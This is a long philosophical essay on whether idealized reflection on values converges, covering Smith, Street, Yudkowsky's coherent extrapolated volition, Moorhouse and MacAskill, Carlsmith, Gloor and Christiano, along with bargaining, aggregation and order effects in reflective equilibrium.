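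Smith also claims that nobody would have any reasons if fully rational desires did not converge. He argues that a person's reasons would then depend on whatever desires they happened to start with, which is arbitrary, and that arbitrary facts can't justify anything. Sobel replies that Humeans reject this last claim, since they think a preference for chocolate gives someone a reason to choose chocolate whether or not they could rationally have lacked it. He also finds it absurd that a person would have no reason to avoid pain unless all other rational agents would come to share their desires. If Smith were right that reasons require convergence but wrong that desires converge, Giovanni would have no reason to follow any set of values, rather than several permissible sets to choose from.

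Smith's evidence for convergence is historical. Moral argument tends to produce agreement, and he thinks the best explanation is that people gradually arrive at moral truths that are a priori but far from obvious. Sobel lists other explanations. Many successful arguments contained factual or logical mistakes, or won over people who were badly placed to object. Others worked because the audience already shared the speaker's moral vocabulary and upbringing, or because the speaker was persuasive for reasons unrelated to the argument. To support his view, Smith would need repeated historical cases in which facts and logic led very different cultures to agree. Parfit's remark about religion, which Smith endorses, weakens his case further. If religious authority produced much of the past agreement, that agreement is poor evidence about what well-informed people would conclude without that authority.

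Because Smith's claim covers every possible rational agent, one imaginary exception would refute it. Gilbert Harman proposed a successful criminal who sees no reason to spare his victims. Smith accused the criminal of intellectual arrogance for sticking to his opinion when almost everyone else disagrees. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that this reply is inadequate and that Smith's condition is stronger than it looks, since it requires a full convergence of desires. A criminal might listen carefully to everyone, admit that he could be mistaken, think it through again, and still not care about his victims.

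Sharon Street's 2009 paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* considers a stranger exception, a man Parfit imagined who cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way but doesn't care at all about what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this plainly irrational. Street defends such people, whom she calls ideally coherent eccentrics, and concludes that what matters is contingent. On her view, what someone has reason to do depends on the values they bring to reflection, and someone with odd enough values could reflect perfectly and keep them.

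The details of the case affect how convincing this is. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post in reply to Street, describes a version in which the man's indifference vanishes at midnight as Tuesday begins, so that he bitterly regrets having scheduled an agonizing operation. Street points out that the man's earlier and later selves would then be at war. Smith could say that someone with a concern for coherence would want to end this conflict. But Smith couldn't say this about a man who stayed just as indifferent during the operation. He could only object that nothing about Tuesdays justifies treating them differently, and the man might answer that nothing further justifies caring about the other six days either.

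The eccentrics are a serious problem for convergence among all possible reasoners, but a much smaller one for convergence among humans, because nobody is known to be indifferent to future Tuesdays. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith rejects his 1994 book's account of how reason can criticize the things people want for their own sake, and looks for a better one in the nature of agency. Every agent, however strange its aims, has to learn about the world and act in it, so even the criminal and the eccentric might have something in common with everyone else. Getting from there to caring about victims would take a further argument.

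### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposes that a very advanced AI should estimate how far people's values converge, since its designers might not want to wait for philosophers to settle the question. The AI would model each living person and predict what they would want if they knew more, had thought more, and "had grown up farther together", including how they would influence one another. It would then act on the wishes that people would share.

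Yudkowsky describes the quality of such a prediction with three quantities, which he calls ad hoc:

- **Spread** is the extent to which a person's extrapolated wishes are random or can't be predicted. Someone may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow because of quantum randomness, unknown facts, or a calculation that is too hard to do.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. A muddled person would not want the banana if they had it, and would complain if they didn't.
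- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At a short distance they would readily agree. At a medium distance they would need a long education before it seemed obvious. At a long distance they would find it incomprehensible.

Giovanni's three clashing judgements are a muddle, and galaxy Joe's mirrored machines are at a long distance from ordinary Joe. If Giovanni tossed a coin to decide which judgement to give up, and the choice lasted, that would produce spread. But spread measures more than underdetermination. A person might have exactly one endpoint that no computer could find, and by this definition their wishes would have as much spread as those of someone whose endpoint really depended on a coin toss.

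Coherence means strong agreement between many people's extrapolated wishes, with little spread or muddle in the area of agreement and no strong opposition. It differs from a majority vote because a strong, settled wish held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Coherence is a matter of degree and can differ between questions. For instance, the AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposition. Yudkowsky doubts that there is a single grand moral theory for everyone to find, so his proposal doesn't depend on one.

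Where people's wishes diverge, the AI would leave options open and wait for humanity to decide. It would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's unimaginably distant future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons that nobody alive can understand. Yudkowsky doesn't think this justifies filling people's lives with cheesecake, though it probably does justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If spread and muddle were too great everywhere, the AI would not guess. It would call a programmer or shut itself down, so that the project would "fail visibly and safely". (Yudkowsky had second thoughts about some of these rules before he finished the essay, because a system that needs broad agreement for every change may find it hard to correct its own first draft.)

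A later account of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, uses pizza toppings as an example of harmless disagreement. If people would all want not to be turned into paperclips but would never agree on toppings, the AI should protect them from the paperclip maximizer and let them order their own pizza. The article also considers someone whose preferences among three toppings are circular, like Francene's among cities. The AI could predict what this person would ask for after learning that their preferences were circular. If the answer varied wildly with how someone explained this to them, the AI could let them choose among all three at once, give them the one they would enjoy most, or not intervene.

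Leaving options open is a sensible way to handle path dependence when little is at stake and each person can settle on a different answer. It is less helpful for questions that need one answer for everyone, such as how many people there should be or whether it is permissible to create minds that enjoy servitude. Some of these decisions can't be postponed forever.

Repeated attempts can also bias the measurement. According to Arbital, if the AI found no coherence at all, even about paperclips, the designers would probably have chosen a silly way of extrapolating people's wishes and should think again. This is reasonable after one bad result, but designers who discard every procedure that fails to produce agreement will eventually find one that produces it, whether or not good reflection would. Arbital acknowledges part of this danger, warning that a team on its twelfth attempt would probably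 stop at the first answer whose flaws were hidden. Yudkowsky suggests a limit of about three attempts.

A commenter on the forum post *CEV* thinks the two halves of the proposal conflict, because the further one extrapolates people's wishes, the harder it is to make them cohere. The commenter would prefer to find what people agree on now and extrapolate from that. If extrapolating first and finding agreement first gave different results, someone would have to choose between the two orders before the AI could measure anything.

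Yudkowsky expects the AI to ask people's extrapolated selves how they would like to be extrapolated, and to improve its procedure accordingly. He admits that different starting procedures might lead to different self-consistent endpoints, and that a bird singing outside the programmers' window could affect which one humanity reached. If several endpoints each turned out best by their own standard, he would accept any of them that was a nice place to live. He hopes for convergence on the most important questions, but he doesn't think a good outcome requires a single endpoint.

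### What present agreement shows

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, argues against expecting a demanding kind of convergence, in which most people with power come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and are motivated to promote it. They must also want what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Someone devoted to fighting poverty doesn't meet this condition if she would carry on in the same way after learning that something else was better.

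Moorhouse and MacAskill found that a surprising number of early readers expected even a world dictator, given the right conditions, to work out what was best and do it. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill says that some people who hold this view are quite sceptical about objective moral truth. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such convergence is unlikely. They set a high standard for the outcome partly because they believe a small moral error could eliminate most of the future's potential value, which is a separate and disputed claim.

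People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but this agreement may not extend to their ultimate aims, because these things are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter can both support a hospital. With much better technology, the first might want to create minds that feel uniform bliss and have hardly any preferences, and the second would see little value in them.

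People also have reasons to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until it came under intense pressure from the US government. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Their agreement with other Americans is real, but it would be odd to explain it by independent moral reflection.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's most interesting argument is that people have hardly begun to reflect. Two walkers who set off from the same spot must be close together after ten metres, but that is little evidence of where they will be after a hundred miles. In a footnote, *Convergence and Compromise* models reflection as independent random walks in a plane. The expected distance between any two views then grows with the square root of time. A hundred miles is about 16,000 times as far as ten metres, so walkers who took 16,000 times as many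 steps would end up about 127 times as far apart on average.

The model shows that present agreement is compatible with enormous future disagreement. It can't show that disagreement is likely, because it assumes that nothing pulls the walkers together. Suppose each coordinate x of a person's view follows

dx = −kx dt + σ dW,

where dW is the random part, σ is its size, and k is the strength of a pull toward zero. If k is zero, the variance of x is σ²t, which grows for ever. If k is positive, the variance levels off at σ²/2k, however long people reflect. Moral facts, human nature or the force of good arguments might each provide such a pull. Early agreement can't reveal whether one exists, since with or without a weak pull the walkers look much the same after ten metres.

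A stronger argument for convergence might appeal to moral progress, which covers a longer period. Over the last few centuries, many societies have turned against slavery and accepted democracy and more equal treatment of women. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that modern people judge history by modern values, so history will seem to have been heading toward them. The trend might be an accident of who industrialized first and who won the major wars. Industrial economies or the need to trade peacefully might also have produced it, in which case it could stop when AI does most of the work. Values may also not be converging now. A study by Jackson and Medvedev, which Moorhouse and MacAskill cite but have not vetted, found that Western countries and others grew further apart over forty years on matters such as divorce, homosexuality and euthanasia.

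How much progress there has been also depends on what one counts. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 it was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year. A total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of wellbeing, might regret that American families became smaller, since the country could otherwise have had over a billion people. And much of the clearest progress happened because mistreated people organized and protested. Farmed animals and people who will never be born can't do this, and designers might train digital minds never to complain.

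These are good reasons not to infer full convergence from history, and they strengthen Sobel's objection to Smith. They are compatible with a weaker claim, that better information and argument improved people's views on some questions. Someone could believe this about slavery without predicting agreement about population size.

### What more reflection would change

Artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, could make far more reflection possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine each person running billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years, from different starting points and by different methods. This should remove many disagreements that rest on factual mistakes, or on errors of reasoning that people recognize once somebody points them out. If most moral disagreement is of this kind, people's moral views would become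 much more alike.

More reflection would not remove disagreements that come from different starting values or different standards of good reflection. Some people would also not want to follow the results. Someone buying their partner a birthday present may suspect that, after thinking for long enough, they could no longer justify favouring their partner over a stranger. Most people would still buy the present. Others would ask their AI to reflect only within the limits of their religion or ideology, as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook. Even a willing listener might not understand the argument, which the paper compares to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

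These are obstacles to acting on idealized values. An idealizing subjectivist can accept all of them and still believe that reflection has a single endpoint, because what Giovanni would value after reflection doesn't depend on whether he ever reflects. The billions of simulations are more relevant, because they would make the dispute testable. If Giovanni's simulated selves all reached the same values by different acceptable routes, he would have excellent evidence of intrapersonal convergence.

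Abundance might lead people to act similarly even if their values differed. Suppose someone's satisfaction is ln x + 0.001y, where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on others. The next unit adds about 1/x if they spend it on themselves and 0.001 if they spend it on others, so someone with a million units should keep 1,000 and give away the other 99.9%. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept this reasoning but point out that y needn't be altruistic. Some people might want ever more galaxies to own, or shrines to themselves. Present-day billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their wealth could earn at a 5% return, which is less than one would expect if wealth reliably made altruism dominant.

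### With and without moral facts

Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that convergence is doubtful whether or not there are objective moral facts. If there are, people are more likely to end up with the same moral beliefs, but the truth may be very strange by present standards, and people may not want to act on it. Some philosophers think that believing an act to be wrong necessarily gives a person some motivation to avoid it. In that case, people may avoid learning unwelcome moral truths, much as some avoid lectures about giving to charity. Others think someone can sincerely believe an act is wrong and have no motivation to avoid it. In that case, people might share a morality that few of them follow.

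If there are no objective moral facts, the standard has to come from people themselves, perhaps from what their idealized selves would want. An objectively correct way of idealizing people could still lead them to agree, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think this fits poorly with the reasons for being a subjectivist. Someone who doubts that morality is objective has little reason to follow an objective rule for reflecting if they would rather reflect in some other way. Smith would answer that the demands of rationality apply to everyone and are less mysterious than moral facts. But the demands he lists seem too weak to produce agreement.

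Without a shared procedure, ethics has what have been called free parameters, details that neither the facts nor logic determine. Two people who both become classical utilitarians, wanting the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, may still disagree about what happiness is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including many that no human has had. People who are not utilitarians have even more questions to settle, such as whether beauty matters apart from anyone's enjoyment of it, and how quickly additional amounts of a good lose their value. Agreement on all these details has been compared to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

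Reflection procedures also have free parameters, such as how much weight to give simple theories, which Carlsmith discussed, and how far people are willing to move from their present values. Like Carlsmith's argument, this part of the argument applies even to a single person, whereas disagreement about which experience is best might lead only to differences between people.

How much free parameters matter depends on how exact the agreement has to be. Suppose two people reflect on twenty independent yes-or-no questions and have a 90% chance of agreeing on each one. On average they will agree on eighteen, but the chance that they agree on all twenty is only about 12%. Moorhouse and MacAskill need something like complete agreement, so free parameters are a serious problem for the convergence they have in mind. The same two people have converged well enough for someone who only wants to know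 whether reflective people would condemn slavery. Sobel made a similar point about Smith in 1999, arguing that agreement is easy to find when what people want is described in general terms, and much harder to find when it is described in detail.

In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill report that some commenters said that after reflection they would want other people to get what those people want, which would bring everyone's values closer together. They answer that such a person may be like a six-year-old who is sure that he and a classmate will be best friends for ever, since the person and those other people will have changed enormously by the end of reflection. This is a fair warning about affection for particular people, but it is less convincing against a general wish for others to flourish, which doesn't depend on their remaining similar.

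The paper also argues against a popular middle position, that humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs. If human nature is too weak to settle the free parameters, something else would have to, such as the strength of the arguments or the felt goodness of certain experiences, and this could influence other minds too. The paper therefore argues that it is more likely that almost nobody converges or that many kinds of mind do. This reasoning again depends on requiring great precision. Human nature could lead people to agree about cruelty without leading them to agree about the best possible experience.

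Moorhouse has since softened his position slightly. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, he calls it coherent to trust that the processes guiding the future will converge on what is valuable, or will resemble one's own idealized reflection closely enough. He thinks the essays make such views less tenable than they first appear, but that the views are "not totally doomed". A reader in the same thread questions the image that opens *Convergence and Compromise*, a voyage to one small island. The reader agrees that society will probably never reach the island, but would rather improve the ship so that it keeps moving into better waters wherever it ends up.

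## The view that several endpoints are acceptable

A person can accept that ideal reflection might lead them to any of several endpoints and still think it well worth doing. The mildest version of this view treats the problem as ordinary vagueness, like that of baldness. Carlsmith considers this reply to his own worries in *On the limits of idealized values*. None of his remotely plausible idealized selves wants him to torture cats, so doing so would be a mistake for him, even if those selves disagree about other things. He also suggests that he might rightly prefer the world any of them would create to the one he would create without further reflection.

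This view is more reassuring if the world Joe would create at one endpoint is also good by the standards of the others. Suppose he has two possible endpoints, and the world he would create today scores 20 out of 100 by the standards of both. At each endpoint, he would create a world that scores 100 by that endpoint's standards. If that world scores 80 by the other's standards, he should be glad to reach either endpoint. If it scores only 21, reaching either is still an improvement by both standards, but most of what he could gain depends on which one he reaches.

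### Choosing as well as discovering

Carlsmith goes beyond tolerating several endpoints. He contrasts passive and active ethics, terms he takes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In passive ethics, a person treats every choice as an attempt to match an existing standard, such as the moral facts or the wishes of their idealized self. Carlsmith thinks people eventually have to choose without such a standard. Suppose people should do whatever they would do with full information, and Joe now has full information. If he asks what he should do, the answer is whatever he would do in exactly his present situation. But he would try to do what he should, so he is left with the question he started with.

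Some versions of subjectivism avoid this loop, for example by appealing to desires, which people can have without first deciding to have them. But a fully informed person whose desires conflict still has to deal with that. In active ethics, they settle the conflict by choosing what to stand for, and the choice partly determines who they are.

Choosing among several acceptable endpoints sounds arbitrary, and Carlsmith says he has no worked-out answer to that objection. He does think such choices differ from the one facing Buridan's ass, the donkey that stands between two identical bales of hay and doesn't care which it gets. A woman who gives up a career abroad to look after her father may care deeply about both and have no standard that ranks them. This difference shows that her choice matters to her, but not that she had more reason to choose one option than the other, which is what the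 critic wanted to know.

Active ethics would make a difference even if all good reflection converged. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could refuse to follow that self, even if every good procedure led to it. This is comforting, but it weakens one of the main attractions of idealizing subjectivism, that it explains how people can be wrong about their values. By the same reasoning, Harriet can reject a kinder idealized self and go on hoping that her colleague suffers. Carlsmith can still say that she is mistaken about how to get what she wants, but not that her idealized self proves her wrong to want it, unless she chooses to give that self authority.

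He would rather treat idealized selves as advisers. He sometimes imagines a ghost version of himself that can go anywhere, watch any life and replay history with changes. If the ghost told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen. He then lets the ghost copy itself, build a civilization and experiment with its own mind. Versions of this civilization might diverge even if they started out very similar, which would make "whatever the ghosts end up valuing" a poor definition of value. The divergence is less of a problem for advice, because he can follow the ghosts closely at first and rely on them less as he stops understanding them.

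### When to stop deferring

Someone with good advisers still has to decide when to stop consulting them. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Lukas Gloor approaches this decision by dividing a reflection procedure into an environment (the resources a person has) and a strategy (how they use those resources). His favourite environment is something like a comfortable mansion by a lake, with a superintelligent AI adviser that tries not to push any values of its own. Guests can experiment on simulated copies of themselves, for instance to find out whether reading Derek Parfit or Peter Singer after discovering LessWrong, rather than before, would have changed their values. When they are ready, they give the adviser a precise specification of their values.

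Strategies range from open-minded to conservative. An open-minded guest tries to learn as much as possible without favouring any view, while a conservative guest protects some opinions, which Gloor calls convictions, from change. Every guest has to form some convictions eventually, or they would never finish reflecting. If there were a moral truth to find, guests should form their convictions when they could see it. Gloor thinks there probably isn't one, and that without one, no single time is right for everybody.

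Gloor mainly argues that guests have to make many judgement calls before they can start reflecting. Years alone in the mansion could make them lonely, but any companions would influence them. Nobody there is poor or ill, so guests may lose the sense of urgency that leads some people to devote their lives to helping others. With nobody to impress, they might think more honestly, or they might adopt values that could never motivate them in ordinary life. Gloor asks why people who trust themselves to settle these questions in advance shouldn't also settle some moral questions, since they probably know more about cruelty than about designing simulated lives.

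The mansion also has dangers like that of the bliss machine. Gloor warns that a guest who set out to study pleasure might spend centuries in pleasure simulations and forget why they came. Someone who already cares deeply about something may reasonably decline to risk it.

In a comment on the post, Wei Dai doubts that it is safe to form moral convictions while people are so confused about other philosophical questions, such as the nature of consciousness. Dai also doesn't see how anyone could form them, since a persuasive counterargument might always turn up later. The only sure protection would be to avoid thinking about it, which could damage the rest of one's beliefs. Gloor replies that people with a conviction only need to be very confident that they won't change their minds, and that they will occasionally be wrong about this. This makes convictions less dogmatic, but it also makes them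 predictions, and nobody has experience of how they respond to centuries of argument. A person might still be justified in predicting that they will go on opposing torture, but a prediction of what they will think about population size would be hard to justify.

Gloor doesn't mind if a person turns out to have several endpoints, so long as they understood the possibility and wouldn't have reflected differently because of it. He compares morality to athletic fitness. A marathon runner and a sprinter can each train hard for their own ideal of fitness without thinking the other is mistaken. Similarly, someone can find one of several defensible moralities compelling while knowing that other thoughtful people will choose differently.

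He therefore rejects the argument that people should always postpone their convictions because they gain if there is a moral truth for everyone to converge on and lose nothing if there isn't. Postponing them is good advice for someone who is still undecided, but someone who already has convictions can lose something by waiting. For example, a runner who loves marathons gives up something they value if they stop training until everybody agrees about what fitness is.

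### Small steps

In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, suggests a way to defer to idealized selves without choosing the whole procedure in advance. He says that asking what an idealized version of oneself would judge good is a useful heuristic but doesn't work as a definition. People who are busy preventing catastrophes or competing with one another are badly placed to work out what is good, so they could begin by removing the risk of extinction and some kinds of destructive conflict. From that safer position, they could choose the next improvement better than anyone can now. The process would continue in this way, with the people at each stage approving the next step.

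In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a similar process for guiding a powerful AI. A person judges only what happens to them over the next day and whom they would trust to decide after that, usually a version of themselves from the near future. Each delegate then chooses the next, until the delegates understand enough to judge the far future. Ordinary Joe would have to decide whether to trust tomorrow's Joe, but not whether galaxy Joe is right about the mirrored machines.

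Small errors could accumulate. If each daily handover had a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing something important, the chance of ten years without a loss would be about 2.6%. Later delegates might notice a loss and repair it, but not if they had lost the concern that would have made them notice.

Christiano thinks the simple heuristic loses most of its value after a few steps have fixed the most obvious problems. People then face hard questions about which idealizations are best, and eventually about what is good. Even the early steps involve values. In a group, an early reform can change who holds power. Similarly, a reflection procedure can favour some of a person's conflicting desires over others.

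Small steps therefore don't guarantee a single endpoint, but they give a person some reason to accept the endpoint they reach, because the person agreed to every change.

### Acting on several endpoints

Suppose some of Joe's idealized selves want to fill a galaxy with happy puppies and others want to fill it with mirrored machines. He could follow whatever they agree on, let them bargain, or pick one.

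Following their agreement tells him not to torture cats, but it doesn't tell him what to do with the galaxy. As with the seats in the parliamentary model, he also has to decide which selves count. If one in a million of them likes torturing cats, strict unanimity would remove even that prohibition. And a series of choices can lead him astray. Suppose that he has world A, and that the two endpoints score three worlds as follows:

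| World | Score by puppy standards | Score by machine standards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 8 |
| C | 9 | 3 |

The endpoints rank A and B differently, so no ranking they share forbids Joe to swap A for B. They also rank B and C differently, so he may then swap B for C, which both endpoints rank below A. He can avoid this by remembering that he had A and refusing anything both endpoints rank below it. But then whether he may swap B for C depends on whether he gave up A to get B.

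Averaging the scores would produce a complete ranking, but only if the endpoints' scores are on a common scale. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate how much the scale can matter. They compare a cautious option, which has a 90% chance of producing a happy civilization confined to the solar system, with a bold one, which has a 70% chance of producing the best feasible future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst feasible future. They then average the options' values under three utilitarian theories. The first sets no limit on how good or bad the world can be, the second limits both, and the third limits only how good it can be.

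If all three theories count the gap between extinction and the best future as the same size, the bold option comes out far worse than extinction. If Moorhouse and MacAskill instead match the theories in pairs, on the matters where each pair seems to agree, the bold option easily beats the cautious one, even though the theories and probabilities are the same. The example concerns uncertainty about which theory is right, but anyone who averages endpoints has to do the same arithmetic.

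Bargaining doesn't need a common scale, but it does depend on what each party would get if they failed to agree. The mathematician John Nash proposed that the parties should choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains over no deal. Suppose the puppy side and the machine side are dividing a galaxy, and each values its share in proportion to its size. If both would get nothing without a deal, they split the galaxy equally. If the puppy side would get 40% without a deal and the machine side nothing, the puppy side's share s has to maximize (s − 0.4)(1 − s), which gives it 70%. Real bargainers may know what they would get without a deal, but Joe would have to make up these amounts for his idealized selves because they don't own anything.

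Picking one endpoint is simpler, but Joe still has to choose it himself or toss a coin, and if he tosses a coin he has to set the odds.

So every rule requires Joe to make a further choice that the endpoints don't settle. This is a serious problem if the endpoints alone were supposed to determine what is valuable for Joe, but a smaller one if he only wants good advice. As Carlsmith points out, people who can't agree on a voting procedure may still all reject one that makes everyone lose horribly. The choice of rule matters most when the rules recommend different things and Joe can't reverse the result, as with the galaxy.

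### When near misses lose most of the value

Someone who is comfortable with several endpoints may be assuming that the world judged best from any one endpoint is nearly as good by the standards of the others. *No Easy Eutopia* gives reasons to doubt this. Moorhouse and MacAskill set the value of extinction at 0 and the value of the best feasible future at 1. A future has a value of 0.5 if it is as good as a 50–50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction, and they call any future above 0.5 mostly great.

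They then describe a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live happily and do almost anything they want, without war or environmental destruction. Such a society could still have a grave flaw that its inhabitants don't notice. They might own digital minds as property, for example, or the population might be far too small by the standards of people who want as many happy lives as possible.

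A single flaw could be so costly because the value of the future may be a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, and not their sum. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to someone whose life is going well in every way except that they have severe depression. The depression doesn't just subtract one good thing from their life, since it also spoils much of the rest. The two ways of combining factors give very different results:

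| Scores on the factors | Value if the factors multiply | Value if they add, with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ten factors at 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Five factors at 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Nine factors at 1 and one at 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.91 |

If a future's value is the product of ten factors with equal scores, each factor has to reach about 0.93 for the future to be mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider five independent factors, each equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. The average product is about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile reaches 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile reaches about 0.48.

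Suppose the world Joe would favour at either of two endpoints scores 0.9 on each of ten factors by the standards of the other. The endpoints look close when compared factor by factor. If value is the sum of the factors, either world has 90% of the value possible by the other endpoint's standards, and Joe can pick either endpoint with a clear conscience. If value is the product of the factors, about two thirds of the possible value is lost by the standards of the endpoint he doesn't pick.

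This is a powerful objection, but it depends on what a score of 0.9 means. If the factors multiply, a world that scores 0.9 for diversity loses a tenth of the value of everything else in it because its inhabitants are too alike. It is hard to know whether a given lack of diversity would reduce that value by a tenth or a hundredth, and ten factors at 0.99 each still give a total of 0.90. An idealizing subjectivist can also say that whether the factors multiply depends on the endpoint. They might multiply under some of Joe's endpoints and add under others, and the endpoints under which they add would be much easier to satisfy.

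But adding doesn't always make a view easy to satisfy. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so for a total utilitarian, a utopia that filled only the Milky Way would have about one 20-billionth of the available value. Views that limit how much value there can be are often hard to satisfy too. Suppose one happy solar system gets halfway to the upper limit on good things, and one miserable solar system gets halfway to an equal limit on bad things. A civilization that spread happiness to 10²² stars but left a single solar system in misery would lose half the value it could have had.

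Moorhouse and MacAskill find that only a narrow class of views is easy to satisfy. These views count only the difference humanity makes, subtract the bad from the good, and cap the result at a fairly low level. Oddly, this means that if millions of galaxies of good things exactly balance the bad ones, adding one more happy solar system can turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one.

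Even so, a small fraction of the best feasible value may be a great deal. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse warns that talk of fractions can make such futures sound barren, when they could be wildly better than the present and all the joy in them would be real. He also describes someone who would be satisfied if their own neighbourhood went as they wanted and the rest of the universe contained nothing morally repugnant. If one of Joe's endpoints had values like these, he could satisfy it almost completely and still have nearly all of the universe left for the others.

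### Trade and threats

By the same reasoning, people with different values can trade. In an example from Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering. On a larger scale, people with common-sense values could have the Milky Way, and total utilitarians could have every other galaxy. The first group would get nearly everything it wanted, and the second would give up only one galaxy in 20 billion. People could also create things that satisfy two views at once. If some want bliss and others want wisdom, they could agree to create beings with plenty of both. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent AI to make such deals easier to find and enforce.

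Trade helps much less if both sides want as much as possible of different things. If the puppies and the machines each need whole galaxies and nothing satisfies both sides, the best compromise may be no better for either than keeping its own share. Having similar values can even reduce the gains from trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine two people who both care most about worship but worship different gods, and a third who cares about the environment. Either believer could gain more from a deal with the environmentalist than with the other believer. Joe's endpoints might resemble the two believers, since they all grew from the same person's concerns.

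Threats could undo many of the gains. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat many of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and so lose resources to people who make them freely. Threats that people carry out would be especially harmful if bad things matter more than good ones. If a star's worth of misery counts a hundred times as much as a star's worth of happiness, misery at 1% of stars would outweigh happiness at the other 99%.

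Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied threats in depth, and they aren't sure that a legal system to prevent threats would be stable or acceptable to everyone. They think that if people could prevent threats, compromise would lead to a mostly great future on every kind of view they consider except those on which value keeps rising in proportion to resources.

Joe's idealized selves can't threaten him, because they are only hypothetical. But if he simulated them and let them bargain, one could commit to ruining what the others valued unless they gave it a larger share. In Nash's scheme, this would work by making the others worse off if no deal were reached. Joe could forbid such commitments when he set up the negotiations, but he would have much less control over other people whose reflection had led them to different values.

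## Do tie-breaks and order change the endpoint?

Joe needs a rule for handling several endpoints only if he has several. Critics of reflective equilibrium have long suspected that people have more than one. In 2010, Kelly and McGrath granted for the sake of argument that each person has one endpoint, but argued that people who start with different judgements can all follow the method without making a mistake and still finish with different views. They thought this made the method too weak to justify anyone's conclusions, because a good method should bring careful people closer together over time.

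Bonevac had already disputed this in 2004. According to Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Bonevac used the formal theory of belief revision to argue that reflection is path-dependent, either because the order of the steps matters or because the method allows different revisions at the same step.

McPherson, in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*, uses the point about order against Rawls's ideal, in which a person has considered every reasonable argument. Twenty arguments can come in more than two quintillion orders. McPherson thinks it very plausible that these would not all lead to the same moral theory, or even to similar ones. If so, there may be no fact about what someone would believe after hearing all the arguments, only about what they would believe after hearing them in a particular order. In support, McPherson cites experiments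 in which the order of two moral puzzles affected people's answers. The experiments show that order affects real people, but an idealized person might correct for it.

Another example in the same paper suggests how order could affect even a careful reasoner. People judge some acts wrong even when those acts would have the best results. Josh Greene has argued from psychological evidence that these judgements are after-the-fact rationalizations. McPherson thinks the argument fails but is reasonable enough that anyone seeking equilibrium has to consider it. Someone who hears it early and accepts it will stop using those judgements as evidence, and so may lose the best reasons for rejecting the argument. Someone who hears it late may have already built the judgements into a theory they find convincing, and conclude that Greene must be wrong. In the notation Vₜ₊₁ = F(Vₜ, aₜ), an argument of this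 kind changes F as well as V.

### When order cannot matter

At least one way of changing one's mind is immune to order. A Bayesian reasoner gives each hypothesis a probability, and on learning some evidence multiplies the odds of the hypothesis by how much more likely that evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. After two pieces of evidence, E₁ and E₂, the odds of a hypothesis H are

prior odds × P(E₁ | H)/P(E₁ | not H) × P(E₂ | H, E₁)/P(E₂ | not H, E₁).

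The two fractions multiply to P(E₁ and E₂ | H)/P(E₁ and E₂ | not H), which is the same whichever piece of evidence comes first. Suppose someone starts with 50% confidence in H, one piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 4, and the other halves them. Their confidence goes from 50% to 80% to 67% in one order, and from 50% to 33% to 67% in the other.

Order matters for someone who moves their confidence halfway toward whatever the latest argument supports. If they start at 50% and hear an argument for the hypothesis and then one against it, they go up to 75% and then down to 37.5%. If they hear the argument against it first, they finish at 62.5%. The results differ because the later argument counts for more.

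Order can affect the final opinion only if a person departs from the Bayesian pattern somewhere. They might forget earlier arguments or give them less weight. An early argument might change how they understand a later one, with no matching effect when the order is reversed. Or the total evidence might not be fixed, because what they read first affects what they choose to read next. For example, the man who moved to Delaware and befriended libertarians heard different arguments from the ones he would have heard elsewhere.

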